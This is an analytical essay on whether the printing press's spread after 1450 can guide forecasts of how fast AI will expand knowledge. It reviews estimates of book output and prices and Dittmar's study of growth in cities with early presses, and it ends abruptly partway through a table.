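# The printing press as a guide to how fast AI will expand knowledge

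## The comparison and what it is meant to predict

The printing press turned books from handmade goods into mass-produced ones. Johannes Gutenberg brought it into use in Mainz, Germany, around 1450, and by 1500 printers were working in many towns across Europe. Historians have linked the press to the Reformation, the spread of Renaissance learning and the rise of modern science. Politicians, economists and technology executives now compare artificial intelligence (AI) with it. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, for instance, Senator Josh Hawley asked whether AI would be an innovation like the printing press (Tech Policy Press, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI*).

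People usually make the comparison to predict something. If the press made knowledge grow faster, and if AI resembles the press, then events after 1450 should suggest roughly how much faster knowledge will grow now, and how soon. People also use the comparison to sell things. The book historian Sonja Drimmer (2025), in *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge*, calls the phrase in her title a favourite of technology boosters. In *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (2026), a conversation between the novelist Ken Liu, the historian Ada Palmer and the interviewer Beatrice Erkers, Liu suggests that people invoke history to make their own projects look inevitable. He may well be right, but a sales pitch can still contain a claim about timing, and historians have evidence on that.

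### What the press replaced

Early printers settled on a method that began with making metal type. A craftsman cut a letter in relief on the end of a steel punch and struck the punch into a piece of copper, leaving a hollow in the shape of the letter. A founder then fitted the copper into a mould and poured in molten metal, mostly lead. Each pour made another copy of the letter, and all the letters were the same height, so thousands could stand side by side and print evenly. A compositor arranged the letters into pages. Pressmen dabbed the type with an oil-based ink that clung to metal, laid a sheet of paper over it and pulled a bar that screwed a flat plate down onto the sheet. When they had printed enough sheets, the compositor took the page apart and reused the letters.

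Nearly all the skilled labour went into preparing the first copy. Each further copy needed only paper, ink and a few moments at the press. Paper was expensive, though, and a printer had to buy enough for the whole edition before selling any of it, as Palmer stresses in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird*.

A scribe, by contrast, had to write out every copy in full. In *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought*, Elizabeth Eisenstein (1968) estimated that a hard-working copyist produced two books in a little less than a year, while an average early printed edition ran to between 200 and 1,000 copies. Her example was the clerk in Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales*, who longed for twenty books. Ten copyists would have needed about a year to produce them. By 1500, she estimated, one printer could serve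 twenty such clerks.

In a footnote, she bases the second figure on Venice, where some 268 printers produced about two million volumes between 1481 and 1501. That is roughly 370 volumes per printer per year, more than 180 times a copyist's output. Eisenstein called the contrast very rough, and it does overstate the press's advantage, because Venice was a leading centre of the trade and a "printer" in her usage could be the head of a whole workshop. But even if each of the 268 employed ten people, each worker would still have produced some 37 books a year, about eighteen times what a scribe could manage. She therefore argued that historians should describe an abrupt change in output, where many had described a steady rise through the last century of scribes and the first century of print. Paper mills alone could not have had the same effect, because a scribe with cheap paper still needed most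 of a year to write out two books.

### External memory

Books are a form of external memory, which is knowledge stored outside people's heads. Manuscripts were used this way long before print, and databases are now. But before the press, copies were so scarce that even literate people relied heavily on apprenticeship, conversation and trained memorisation. Eisenstein thought that hearsay and the memory arts became less important once people could learn more by reading.

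One reason to expect more accessible external memory to lead to discoveries is that it makes it easier to find out what others already know. A scholar who has to travel for a month to check a single passage in a distant library will check only the passages that seem worth the trip, and will sometimes spend years working out what somebody else has already written down. Printed books brought many of those passages into the scholar's own study. From the 1480s, printers also added running heads, tables of contents, cross-references and other aids that made texts quicker to search.

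Cheap books also let one reader compare many sources. Two books make one pair, while the twenty on the clerk's shelf make 190. Most pairs yield nothing, so discoveries may increase much more slowly than possible comparisons. But contradictions are hard to notice until a reader has the texts side by side. Printers issued both maps based on the ancient geographer Ptolemy and world maps from the twelfth century, and Eisenstein suggested that the resulting confusion itself encouraged people to resolve it. Sailors' hand-drawn charts had long been more accurate than either, but few people had seen them.

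Correction is the remaining route. Readers in distant cities who own the same edition can all turn to the same page, so one of them can report a mistake and the printer can circulate a list of errors that every owner can use. A scribe's correction reached only the copy in front of him and whatever later scribes made from it. (The press multiplied a compositor's slip just as efficiently.)

Eisenstein offered all this as conjecture, and warned that some of it might prove unfounded. Later writers have been less cautious. In *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, published in The Wall Street Journal in 2023, Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher wrote that the press let scholars quickly replicate and share one another's findings, and that this consolidation of information generated the scientific method. They expected AI to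 expand knowledge in a similar way, but saw a large difference in that Enlightenment science advanced by steps others could test and teach, whereas an AI system can give an answer without showing how it got there. William Benzon rejects their account of the press in New Savanna's *Stop it! The printing press did not create the Enlightenment* (2023). He argues that the press spread thought but did not create it, and that the intellectual catalyst was calculation with Arabic numerals, which reached Europe early in the thirteenth century.

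### Reference classes

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to a new case to help predict its outcome. In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster starts with the outcomes of those past cases and then considers the details of the new one.

A family wants a new kitchen, and the builder adds up the separate jobs and promises it in six weeks. The family then asks ten neighbours how long similar kitchens took, and the answers are 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 14 and 20 weeks. The median is ten weeks and nine of the ten kitchens were ready within fourteen, so a sensible forecast is about ten weeks, with plans to cook elsewhere for up to fourteen. The family might lower the forecast if its kitchen is unusually small, but it would need a good reason to return to six weeks.

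The method works here because there are ten neighbours with similar kitchens, and everyone counts the weeks from the day work began. A forecaster who reasons from the press has only one case, which gives no idea of how widely outcomes vary. Adding cases means deciding what counts as similar. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Palmer described an information revolution as a new way of distributing or reproducing information, usually faster or cheaper than the old way. Palmer's earlier essay, *We are an information revolution species* (2023), places woodblocks, the press, the telegraph, radio and television in one series of such revolutions, with AI as the latest. This class fits a machine that copies text, but it less obviously fits one that produces new results. A historical review for the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, warns that without a firm definition of technology historians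 risk "false and superficial equivalences", and it gives AI and the microscope as a pair that might not be comparable at all.

### Four meanings of "knowledge growth"

Neighbours who discuss kitchens all mean weeks. Writers who say that the press made knowledge grow can mean any of four quantities:

- the number of copies made
- the number of distinct works in existence
- the number of people with access to them
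- the number of new findings that survive testing

These can change separately, as they did with one poem. *On the Nature of Things*, by the Roman poet Lucretius, explains the world as atoms moving in empty space. Palmer told the Dwarkesh Podcast that when the book-hunter Poggio Bracciolini recovered it in the early fifteenth century, about two dozen people in the world could read it. By 1600, she said, there had been thirty printed editions and 30,000 people could read it. Thirty editions of a thousand copies would give the same number, so it looks more like a count of copies than of readers. Access certainly widened, helped by notes that explained the hard words to people without expert Latin. The number of distinct works did not rise, since the poem was some sixteen centuries old. As for findings, Palmer credits medical students of the 1560s to 1580s with asking whether atoms might explain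 disease, but experimenters did not establish germ theory until the nineteenth century.

In other cases, these quantities differ even more. Eisenstein noted that one early firm in Augsburg printed 36,000 books when the town had half that many inhabitants. With poor distribution, access grew much less than the number of copies. She also pointed out that old texts multiplied faster than new ones during the first centuries of print. Access to a book does not guarantee that anyone reads it either, since many people who could read never became habitual readers of books.

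The same care applies to present-day science. *How AI could slow scientific progress* notes that research and development spending across the seven largest funding countries rose fourfold between 2000 and 2021, and that the number of people writing research papers has also grown quickly. The essay argues that this growth does not prove progress is faster, because some papers change a whole field while others slightly improve known results. Its example of real progress is plate tectonics, the discovery that the continents move, before which geologists were not asking the right questions. For AI, the four quantities would be roughly the amount of text that models generate, the number of distinct papers, the number of users, and the number of results that hold up when tested.

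### Two lags

Any forecast of speed also needs a starting point and an end point. The adoption lag is the time from an invention to its wide use. The effect lag is the time from wide use to a measurable result, such as new science or economic growth.

For the press, Palmer puts the first lag at around forty years. She told the Dwarkesh Podcast that printers were making money only by the 1490s, because a town like Mainz had too few buyers for hundreds of copies of one book and nobody had yet built a trade to carry them elsewhere. Venice solved part of the problem, since a printer there could give ten copies to each of thirty ships' captains sailing to thirty different cities. Book fairs solved the rest. The effects then came in stages, with pamphlets in the 1510s, newspapers later, and new shocks for about 150 years. She dates the deliberate, systematic pursuit of scientific progress to just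 after 1600, which makes the effect lag for science more than a century, on top of the forty years.

Quick adoption does not imply quick effects. More than a million people signed up for ChatGPT within days of its launch in 2022, but that does not show when, or whether, their use of it would change science. Forecasts also depend on the starting date. In Liu and colleagues' conversation, Palmer argues that the personal computer, the internet, the mobile phone, social media and generative AI all belong to one Gutenberg revolution, the computer. If she is right, that revolution began decades ago, and a forecaster who counts from ChatGPT's launch will place the same milestones much later.

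### Opposite forecasts from the same press

The comparison with Gutenberg leaves so much open that people have drawn quite different predictions from it. Some expect rapid transformation. Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) describes recent months as "the slowest pace of AI-driven change we will ever see". To support the parallel, it says that more copies of books were produced in the first half-century of print than scribes had produced in the previous thousand years. The columnist Steven Boykey Sidley goes further in allAfrica's *Multiple Gutenberg Moments and the Defining Question of Our Age* (2026). Citing the entrepreneur Salim Ismail's remark that the world is living through "20 Gutenberg presses", he argues that several technologies, AI among them, are now speeding one another up.

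Palmer's dates suggest a much slower course, in which decades pass before a technology covers its costs and a century or more before science changes. She told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that the digital revolution was moving on a timescale "quite similar" to that of print, although she had written in her 2023 essay that it "will be faster". The journalism scholar Jeff Jarvis also takes a long view. In Freethink's *How does studying 500 years of the printing press help us tackle the era of AI?*, he says that a technology becomes important only once it is boring, because by then people have accepted it and no longer see it as technology.

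In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argues from the history of the press that nobody can make such forecasts, since no one at the beginning of printing had any real idea of what it would bring. The consequences he has in mind include the scientific revolution, the Wars of Religion and the writings of Lenin, a far wider range than the growth of knowledge in any of its four senses.

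## Counts of presses, books and prices

By 1500, about one European city in nine had a printing press. In *Information Technology and Economic Change*, the economist Jeremiah Dittmar (2011) used two histories of printing and the British Library's catalogue of incunabula, which are books printed in Europe before 1501, to identify 205 cities where somebody set up a press between 1450 and 1500. He compared these with a database of European cities that reached 5,000 inhabitants at any time between 1000 and 1800, of which 1,811 were in the countries in his table. Within modern borders, the share of cities with a press was 16 percent in Germany, 14 percent in Italy, 11 percent in France and 2 percent in England, where only three cities had one.

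Many of the 1,811 cities were still very small in 1500, so the percentage makes the spread look slower than it would have seemed to most townspeople. Dittmar also has population figures for both 1500 and 1600 for a smaller group of 454 cities. Printers had set up in 30 percent of these, which held 58 percent of the group's inhabitants. But 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities still had no press, and neither did important ports such as Bordeaux, Marseilles and Dublin.

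The adoption lag therefore depends on what a forecaster counts as wide use. Within fifty years, at least half of the people in Dittmar's smaller group lived in a city with a press, but far fewer than half of all cities had one.

### What held printers back

Printers guarded the method of casting type more closely than any other secret. Good type needed lead, tin and antimony in proportions that made the metal hard, resistant to corrosion and able to keep its shape as it cooled. When one of his early partners died, Gutenberg sent a servant to the man's house to take a press apart and destroy the evidence before the heirs could get it. The first known manual with instructions for making type, Biringuccio's *Pirotechnia*, appeared only in 1540. Until then, a would-be printer had to learn from someone who already knew. According to Dittmar, nearly all the men who founded presses in the first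 fifty years were Germans. Most had been apprentices of Gutenberg and his partners, or had learned from former apprentices, and cities far from Mainz were less likely to get a press.

A printer who could not cast type had to buy it. A complete set of equipment cost 250 to 600 livres in the early sixteenth century. A livre was worth 18.7 grams of silver, and a Paris craftsman earned about 4.4 grams a day. The cheapest set therefore cost about 1,060 days' wages and the most expensive about 2,550, or roughly four to ten years of work. Printers also had to buy paper, so most needed a backer, and some wandered from town to town looking for one. Two professors at the Sorbonne started the first press in Paris.

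Guilds and governments did little to stop printers at first, because printing was too new for existing guild rules to cover it. A shortage of paper mills doesn't explain which cities went without a press either. Mills had spread into Germany between 1390 and 1450, and Dittmar found no significant link between a city's distance from a mill and its chance of getting a press.

Selling the books was harder than expected. Ada Palmer told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Gutenberg printed 300 Bibles, sold seven of them in Mainz and went bankrupt. She said the bank that seized his press also failed, as did his apprentices when they set up on their own. She seems to be simplifying. Bibliographers put the edition at 158 or 180 copies, and an investor, Johann Fust, took over the business rather than a bank. Fust put Gutenberg's former employee Peter Schoeffer in charge of the shop. At least one firm survived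 in the small landlocked town, since Schoeffer was still printing there in 1480, the date of a sheet described in Bridwell Library's *Papal Indulgence 1480*.

Another failure is much better documented. Conrad Sweynheym and Arnold Pannartz, who brought printing to Italy, moved to Rome in 1467 to find more buyers, and two aristocratic brothers lent them a palazzo to work in. Rylands Collections (2023) recounts that they issued 48 works in about six years, mostly Latin classics and Church Fathers, typically in editions of 275 to 300 copies. Rome did not have enough readers for so many new books, and by 1473 at least six other printers had issued books there. In March 1472 the partners printed an appeal to Pope Sixtus IV in the last volume of a huge biblical commentary. They listed 12,475 volumes they had produced, many of them unsold, and explained that they had nothing left to live on. The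 pope granted them some church incomes in Mainz, but this did not help them sell their stock of unbound books. They published their last book together in May 1473.

Their trouble supports Palmer's main point, that printers could mass-produce books before anyone had a way to distribute them, and moving to a bigger city did not solve the problem. Transport was also expensive. Carrying books about 360 kilometres between Lyons and Poitiers in the late sixteenth century added 20 percent to their price, and Dittmar cites a shipment of 21 books from Lyons to Medina del Campo in Spain that cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in thirty days. If readers in Strasbourg wanted a book published in Wittenberg, a Strasbourg printer would usually reprint it. Towns without a printer had to rely on travelling sellers and word of mouth, so a large output in Venice did not give everyone in Europe access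 to books.

### Estimating the number of books

Nobody at the time counted Europe's books, so historians estimate the total by multiplying the number of editions by the number of copies in a typical edition. They know the number of editions much better than the number of copies. The British Library's catalogue lists more than 28,000 editions from the fifteenth century. At 300 copies each, that would be 8.4 million books, and at 600 copies, 16.8 million.

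*A Census of Print Runs for Fifteenth-Century Books* gathers the surviving evidence on the size of editions, such as contracts, receipts and printers' own statements. It covers just over 250 editions, about 1 percent of those known. The average was around 275 to 300 copies up to 1472, well over 500 for the rest of that decade, nearly 570 in the 1480s and more than 870 in the 1490s. The recorded editions were probably larger than normal, because churches and governments commissioned many of them and kept the paperwork. The 1490s average also includes 5,000 copies of a pamphlet on whether people could eat butter during fasts, almost all of which the authorities confiscated. The census warns against using its averages to calculate total output. Historians who have multiplied an average edition size by the number of editions have estimated totals from eight million to more than twenty million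 items. Bibliopolis' *The survival chance of books* gives 17 million, of which about 520,000 still exist.

The most widely used estimates come from Buringh and Van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the “Rise of the West”*, which covers Western Europe from the sixth century to the eighteenth. For manuscripts, they started with a sample of surviving copies and applied a series of correction factors, since the sample over-represents some regions and periods. For printed books, they counted titles in library catalogues and multiplied by an assumed average print run, which rose from 100 copies in the 1450s to 500 in 1500, and then more slowly to 1,000 by 1800. They counted a new edition of the Bible as another title, but not an exact reprint. They made no allowance for printed editions that have vanished, and they describe their figures as low estimates.

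The table gives their totals from the eleventh century on, which the Wikimedia contributor Tentotwo transcribed in *European Output of Printed Books ca. 1450–1800* (2011). Only books with more than 49 pages count as printed books, which excludes pamphlets and single sheets. The last column is calculated by simple division.

| Century | Manuscripts | Printed copies | Total compared with the century before |
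|---|---|---|---|
| 11th | 212,000 | – | 1.6 times |
| 12th | 769,000 | – | 3.6 times |
| 13th | 1.8 million | – | 2.3 times |
| 14th | 2.7 million | – | 1.6 times |
| 15th | 5.0 million | 12.6 million | 6.4 times |
| 16th | few | 217 million | 12 times |
| 17th | few | 532 million | 2.4 times |
| 18th | few | 984 million | 1.8 times |

Brookings' claim that printers made more books in fifty years than scribes had made in a thousand is narrowly true on these estimates. Scribes made 10.9 million manuscripts from the sixth to the fifteenth century, and printers had made 12.6 million books by 1500. The claim would be false if printers had made only eight million, the bottom of the range. Printing's lead was clear a few decades later. Buringh and Van Zanden, quoted by Our World in Data, estimate that some three million books were produced in 1550 alone, more than scribes had produced in the whole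 fourteenth century.

They also found that book production grew by around 1 percent a year on average over the thirteen centuries. Scribes made about 13,600 manuscripts in the sixth century and printers made 984 million books in the eighteenth, a 73,000-fold increase over twelve hundred years, or 0.93 percent a year. This average is a poor guide to the press's effect, because most of the period came before printing.

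### From 104 years to 43

Growth rates before and after 1450 are more useful. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production*, part of a search for abrupt jumps in the history of technology, uses Buringh and Van Zanden's data to estimate that the time book output took to double fell from 104 years before the press to 43 years after it. Dividing 0.69 by each doubling time gives yearly growth rates of about 0.7 percent and 1.6 percent. Output therefore grew between two and two and a half times as fast after the press.

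The first of these figures is easy to reproduce. Output rose about 203-fold between the sixth century and the fourteenth, which is 7.7 doublings in 800 years, or one every 104 years. The second depends more on the method. Output rose 56-fold between the fifteenth century and the eighteenth, or one doubling every 52 years. AI Impacts got 43 years using data that included a point for every half-century after 1500.

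Either way, the later figure averages centuries with very different growth rates. Between the fifteenth century and the sixteenth, output doubled about every 28 years. The doubling time rose to 77 years over the next interval and 113 years over the last, slightly slower than under the scribes. On these estimates, the press greatly raised the level of book production, but growth then returned to roughly its old rate. A forecaster who expected 1.6 percent growth to continue would have badly overestimated growth in the eighteenth century.

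Part of the growth also comes from assumptions about print runs. Buringh and Van Zanden assume that print runs doubled between 1500 and 1800, which by itself adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. They assume a larger increase, from 100 copies to 500, during the first fifty years of print, the same period in which one would look for a sudden jump.

Totals for a whole century could not show such a jump anyway. Suppose a town makes 100 books a year when a century begins. If output jumps to 300 a year at the halfway mark and stays there, the town makes 5,000 books in the first fifty years and 15,000 in the next fifty. If output instead rises steadily by two books a year, from 100 to 300, it averages 200 a year over the century. The total is 20,000 books in both cases, so a historian who has only that total cannot tell a sudden jump from a gradual rise.

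Half-century totals would distinguish these two histories, since the second town makes 7,500 books and then 12,500. But if the leap from 100 to 300 took twenty years, ten on each side of the halfway mark, the totals would be 5,500 and 14,500. Those are barely different from the totals for the overnight leap, and the errors in real estimates are much larger than that difference. Our World in Data's *Production of printed books per half century* (2026) lists just seven points, one for each half-century from 1475 to 1775.

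AI Impacts measured each jump by the number of years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. It found jumps of 180 years in 1500 and 138 years in 1550, but also jumps of 161 years in 900 and 134 years in 1200, before Western Europe had printing presses. AI Impacts warns that with one data point per century, a jump of a hundred years "might mean nothing perceptible at the one-year scale".

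The AI Impacts page dates the invention of the printing press to 1492 in its summary but to about 1439 in its body. The 1492 date cannot be right, since the average city in Dittmar's group of early adopters had a press by 1476. The error does not affect the doubling times, because the first data point after either date is 1500. But a reader who used the summary's date to work out how long adoption took would think that presses had reached 205 cities in eight years.

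### What happened to prices

Prices are better evidence of access than output is, because output includes books whether or not anyone can afford them. The best-known price series, by Jan Luiten van Zanden, uses Dutch data. According to Dittmar's report of it, the real price of a book fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, then by about half between 1500 and 1800, to a sixth of its 1450 level. The price therefore fell by about 2.2 percent a year in the first period and 0.2 percent a year in the second.

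*Lifestyles of the Rich and Famous* (Clark 2004), a work in progress on the cost of living, compiles English prices from 1209 to 1869. In its series, books became 75 percent cheaper between 1450 and 1530, then settled at about a third of their price before Gutenberg until the late 1700s. The drop agrees well with the Dutch one, but the price before 1450 is uncertain because Clark found only 32 quotes for that whole period. He also had trouble adjusting for the size and quality of each manuscript, so a decade with many expensive books could look like a rise in prices.

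More recent evidence suggests that prices fell for longer. In an article for LSE, Dittmar and the data scientist Skipper Seabold report that they fell by 2.4 percent a year for over a century after Gutenberg, or 1.7 percent after allowing for differences in content, format and illustration. At those rates, prices would have fallen by about 70 or 58 percent after fifty years, close to van Zanden's two-thirds, and by 91 or 82 percent after a hundred years, much more than in the Dutch and English series. Conversable Economist's *What Did Gutenberg's Printing Press Actually Change* (2019) says their chart shows the price of 200 pages falling from weeks of wages to much less than a day's.

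Competition helps explain why book prices kept falling while the press hardly changed. Many cities had only one printer, who could charge monopoly prices. Dittmar and Seabold found that when another firm entered a city's market, book prices there fell by 25 percent. The full drop in prices therefore came only after more people entered the trade, which secrecy about type and the cost of equipment had delayed.

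Printing labour became cheaper much faster than books did. In 1483 the Ripoli press in Florence charged three florins per section to set up and print 1,025 copies of Plato's dialogues, while a scribe might have charged one florin per section for a single copy. Our World in Data uses this example from Eisenstein to calculate that the press was about 341 times cheaper per copy. Yet book prices fell only three- or fourfold in the first decades. The Ripoli charge was for setting up and printing, and a bookseller also had to pay for paper, transport and unsold copies. Our World in Data also cites a later estimate by Clark, based on craftsmen's wages and book prices, that productivity in English book production rose about twentyfold over two hundred years.

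Contemporaries noticed the change early, though some had reason to exaggerate. History of Information's *Printing Decreased the Costs of Books by 80%* quotes a 1468 letter in which Bishop Giovanni Andrea Bussi told Pope Paul II that printing "enables even the pauper to acquire books". Bussi was chief editor for the printers Sweynheym and Pannartz. Four years later he wrote their appeal to the next pope, asking for money because their books had not sold.

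### Whether paper had begun the fall

The printing press may not account for the whole fall in book prices. Europeans had been replacing parchment with paper for several centuries. By 1300, papermakers worked in about twenty places in Catalonia and Italy. In the fourteenth century they opened mills at 25 locations in France, and German mills followed. Clark's English price series has two large drops, one around 1350 and one after the press arrived. The economist Timothy Irwin, whom AI Impacts quotes, attributes the earlier drop to the spread of papermaking.

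If Irwin is right, the estimated size of the press's effect depends on where the earlier trend starts. The fall in prices after Gutenberg looks like a clear break from prices between 1350 and 1450, but if the trend includes the arrival of paper, the fall could continue a decline that had already lasted a century. AI Impacts considers Irwin's explanation plausible, but it had no precise dates for the spread of papermaking in England and thought the early prices too sparse to settle the matter, which seems right given that there are only 32 quotes.

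The manuscript counts suggest that the market was growing before Gutenberg. Scribes produced six and a half times as many books in the fifteenth century as in the twelfth. Cheap paper probably helped, but so did demand. Buringh and Van Zanden found that monasteries mattered most in the early Middle Ages, and that universities and laypeople accounted for most of the later demand. Eisenstein pointed out that paper could not remove the labour of copying, so it does not explain book output in the hundreds of millions. But because the trade was already expanding when the press arrived, attributing all the growth after 1450 to the press in a forecast would overstate its effect.

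### Copies, readers and new knowledge

These records are good evidence that the volume of text rose enormously and that books became much cheaper. They are weaker evidence about who read the books. Literacy in Western Europe may have risen from slightly under 10 percent in 1500 to about a third in 1800, according to Baten and van Zanden's *Book Production and the Onset of Modern Economic Growth* (2008). Buringh and Van Zanden's literacy estimates are not independent confirmation that the new books found readers. According to Our World in Data's notes on *Charting the “Rise of the West”*, the two historians calculated those estimates from the number of books per person, the price of books and an assumption about how strongly demand responds to price. If the book counts are wrong, the literacy estimates will be wrong too.

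Baten and van Zanden use new editions per person to measure advanced reading skills. They argue that this works better than counting signatures on marriage registers, since someone who can sign a name may not be able to read a book. In sixteenth-century Spain, basic literacy rose quickly while book production per person hardly grew. They also expected important books to go through more editions, so the count would partly reflect how much readers valued a work. The count is a reasonable measure of skills and demand but not of discovery, because an old grammar that goes through ten editions adds ten times as much to it as a new astronomical result printed once.

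Most early books did not contain new results. About 72 percent of those printed before 1501 were in Latin, and almost all English books of the late 1400s were on religious subjects. Subjects became more varied after 1500, but a book on a new subject does not necessarily contain a new finding.

Much of the printing was not meant to spread knowledge. Between February 1499 and November 1500, a printer employed by the monastery of Montserrat in Catalonia produced 7,291 copies of books, according to the monastery's accounts in *A Census of Print Runs for Fifteenth-Century Books*. In the same period he printed 189,450 indulgences, about 26 for every book. These sheets promised remission of sins for the living and the dead.

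## Did cities with presses grow faster?

If the press spread useful knowledge, one might expect whole economies to have grown faster after 1450. Economists have looked for this effect and found almost nothing, a puzzle Dittmar describes at the start of his article. Gregory Clark reported in 2001 that productivity had not risen as printing spread, and he called the press's effect on the whole economy "unmeasurably small". In 2005 the economic historian Joel Mokyr ranked the press among the most important inventions for making existing knowledge easier to reach, but he also judged its effect on the whole economy to be small.

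Neither Clark nor Mokyr has changed his mind much. Clark (2000), in *Too Much Revolution*, had already pointed out that for at least 400 years before 1650, English wages fell whenever the population rose, as if the economy's productivity were fixed. Clark (2014), in *The Industrial Revolution*, puts the growth of efficiency close to zero until about 1800, even in successful economies. Mokyr (2020), in *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation?*, grants that the press put scribes out of work, but argues that innovation before the Industrial Revolution was too weak to raise the very low growth rates of the time by much. Few English cities had a press by 1500, so an early effect would be hard to find there, but nobody has found a clear one for Europe as a whole either.

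Part of the explanation is that an industry adds to an economy's productivity roughly in proportion to its share of spending. Clark estimates that printers in England became twenty times as productive over two centuries, or about 1.5 percent a year. If households spent a thousandth of their income on books, printing would have raised the whole economy's productivity by only 0.0015 percent a year, or 0.3 percent over the two centuries. That change would be too small to detect in sixteenth-century wage records.

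This calculation leaves out what people did with the books they read, which historians expect was the source of most of the benefit. A real effect is also easy to miss in national figures. In a summary of his research for the policy site VoxEU, Dittmar compares the puzzle to the one about computers, which had no visible effect on aggregate productivity until the mid-1990s. He therefore looked at individual cities.

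### The comparison between cities

Dittmar compared cities by population because he could not find enough data on wages, the more natural measure. He found wages for only about twenty cities, and only eight of those series reached back to the early 1400s. All eight cities had a press by 1500, so he had no cities without one to compare them with. More people died in early modern cities than were born there, so a city grew only if it attracted migrants, who came mostly for work and better pay. Population is therefore a reasonable sign of how well a city was doing, though it does not measure how much people there knew.

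His population figures are a century apart until 1700. He sorted the cities by whether a printer had set up there between 1450 and 1500, then calculated how much each had grown by 1600. He measured growth in log points, which are based on natural logarithms and are close to percentages when small. For example, 0.19 log points is about 21 percent, and 0.30 is 35 percent.

Before any adjustment, the 135 cities with early presses grew by an average of 0.27 log points between 1500 and 1600, and the 319 others grew by 0.07, with larger cities given more weight. The gap of 0.20 varied greatly by country. It was 0.51 in Spain and 0.16 in France. In Germany and Italy, which together had almost half of the printing cities, it was only 0.04 and 0.02. In the Netherlands, the cities with presses grew more slowly than the rest.

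Over the three centuries to 1800, the overall gap shrinks to 0.07. Dittmar blames war for much of this. Armies fought over the Netherlands for much of the sixteenth century, and the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 emptied many thriving German cities. These were partly religious wars, and printers had helped to spread the Reformation, so he treats them as connected to the press. Wars that printing helped to start may have destroyed some of its economic benefit.

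Printing cities also differed from the others in ways unrelated to books. To account for this, Dittmar used a regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes while holding the others fixed. He included a city's size, its access to the sea or a navigable river, how well its region's institutions protected property, and whether it was a capital, had a university or stood on a Roman site. He also compared cities only with others in the same country.

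With these controls, an early press was associated with 0.19 log points of extra growth between 1500 and 1600. The equivalent figures were 0.18 for a navigable river, 0.34 for an Atlantic port and 0.95 for being a capital. For 1500 to 1800, the estimate for the press is 0.30, compared with 0.07 without the controls. City size accounts for some of the difference, because printers preferred large cities, which tended to grow slowly.

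The number of books a city printed mattered little. Dittmar included editions per inhabitant as a separate factor, and its link with growth was weak in the main sample and vanished in a smaller group of cities with more complete records. He suggests that pamphlets, price lists and other small jobs, which the catalogues mostly miss, mattered more than books, and that the books' subjects also mattered.

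### Growth before the press

Dittmar ran the same comparison for 1400 to 1500 to check whether printers had simply moved to cities that were already growing faster. Cities that would get a press grew by 0.07 log points more than the others, with a standard error of 0.08, so the difference is not statistically significant.

This check is only partly reassuring. It found no clear earlier advantage, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.23, so it cannot rule out one as large as the later advantage of 0.19. The average adopting city also had its press by 1476, so the "before" century includes about 25 years of printing.

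Dittmar also followed 202 cities with population records for every century from 1300 to 1800, and compared each city's growth with its own earlier growth. On this test, the growth advantage of printing cities was 0.09 log points in the fifteenth century and 0.34 in the sixteenth. For the next two centuries the estimates were 0.13 and 0.19, too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The sixteenth century stands out, but these figures don't show when in the century the growth came. A city that got its press in 1476 might have started to pull ahead in 1505 or in 1590. This is a serious gap for forecasters, because the delay between getting a press and growing faster could be thirty years or more than a hundred.

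### What "60% faster" compares

Dittmar gives the most quoted number from this research only in his abstract, where he writes that cities with early presses "grew 60% faster than otherwise similar cities". It is hard to say what this compares, and neither comparison in the following example gives 60 percent. Suppose two towns each had 10,000 people in 1500. The town without a press reaches 12,400 by 1600, while the town with one grows by an extra 0.19 log points and reaches 15,000. The town with the press is then 21 percent larger than the other. One could also say that it grew about twice as fast, since it gained 5,000 people and the other gained 2,400.

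The most likely source of the 60 percent figure is a different calculation. In the VoxEU summary, Dittmar reports an advantage of 60 percentage points from a method that uses each city's distance from Mainz. The published article gives 78 percentage points for that method, and the abstract may have kept an older figure. If so, quoting 60 percent as the simple difference in growth between cities with and without presses overstates it almost threefold.

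### Distance from Mainz

Controls can account only for differences that somebody has measured. Some towns may have been unusually open to new machinery, or had richer merchants, and might have attracted a printer but also grown quickly without one. There is some evidence of this. *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform* (Boerner et al.) reports that towns that already had a mechanical clock were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to adopt the press later.

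One way around the problem is to use an instrumental variable, something that made certain cities more likely to get a press but affected their growth in no other way. The economist then uses only the differences in growth that follow from it. Dittmar chose distance from Mainz. Printing spread outwards from Gutenberg's circle there, and printers had little reason to travel on once they found a profitable town, so cities closer to Mainz were more likely to get a press. He found that, before 1500, a city's distance from Mainz had no significant link to its growth, its size or whether it had a university.

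Each time the distance from Mainz doubled, a city's chance of having a press by 1500 fell by about 4 percentage points, and its growth over the next century fell by about 0.02 log points. If the lower chance of having a press was the only reason for the slower growth, the effect of a press was 0.02 divided by 0.04, or about 0.5 log points. Using unrounded figures, Dittmar gets 0.58 log points, which is equivalent to his 78 percent.

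This estimate of 0.58 log points is very imprecise. Its standard error is 0.29, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 1.15. A press might have made a city anywhere from 1 percent larger to more than three times as large by 1600.

The Mainz estimate is also oddly high. The simple comparison gives 0.19 for all the cities and 0.29 for those with the most complete records. If printers had chosen cities that were already likely to grow, the simple figure should have been too high and the Mainz figure lower. Dittmar offers two explanations. The first is that recording only whether a city had a press by 1500 is a crude measure of how much printing mattered there, which tends to make the effect look smaller than it was. Cities near Mainz may have developed a richer print culture that the record misses. The second is that cities near Mainz may have had more to gain from a press than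 cities elsewhere. Northern Italy, for example, arguably had better institutions than the south and was also closer to Mainz. But when he left out all the Italian cities, the estimate rose to 0.67.

A third possibility is that distance from Mainz affected growth for reasons unrelated to printing. To test this, Dittmar repeated the calculation with distance from five other cities. None gave a significant result:

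| Distance from | Estimated effect of a press (log points) | t statistic (about 2 is significant) |
|---|---|---|
| Mainz | 0.58 | 2.03 |
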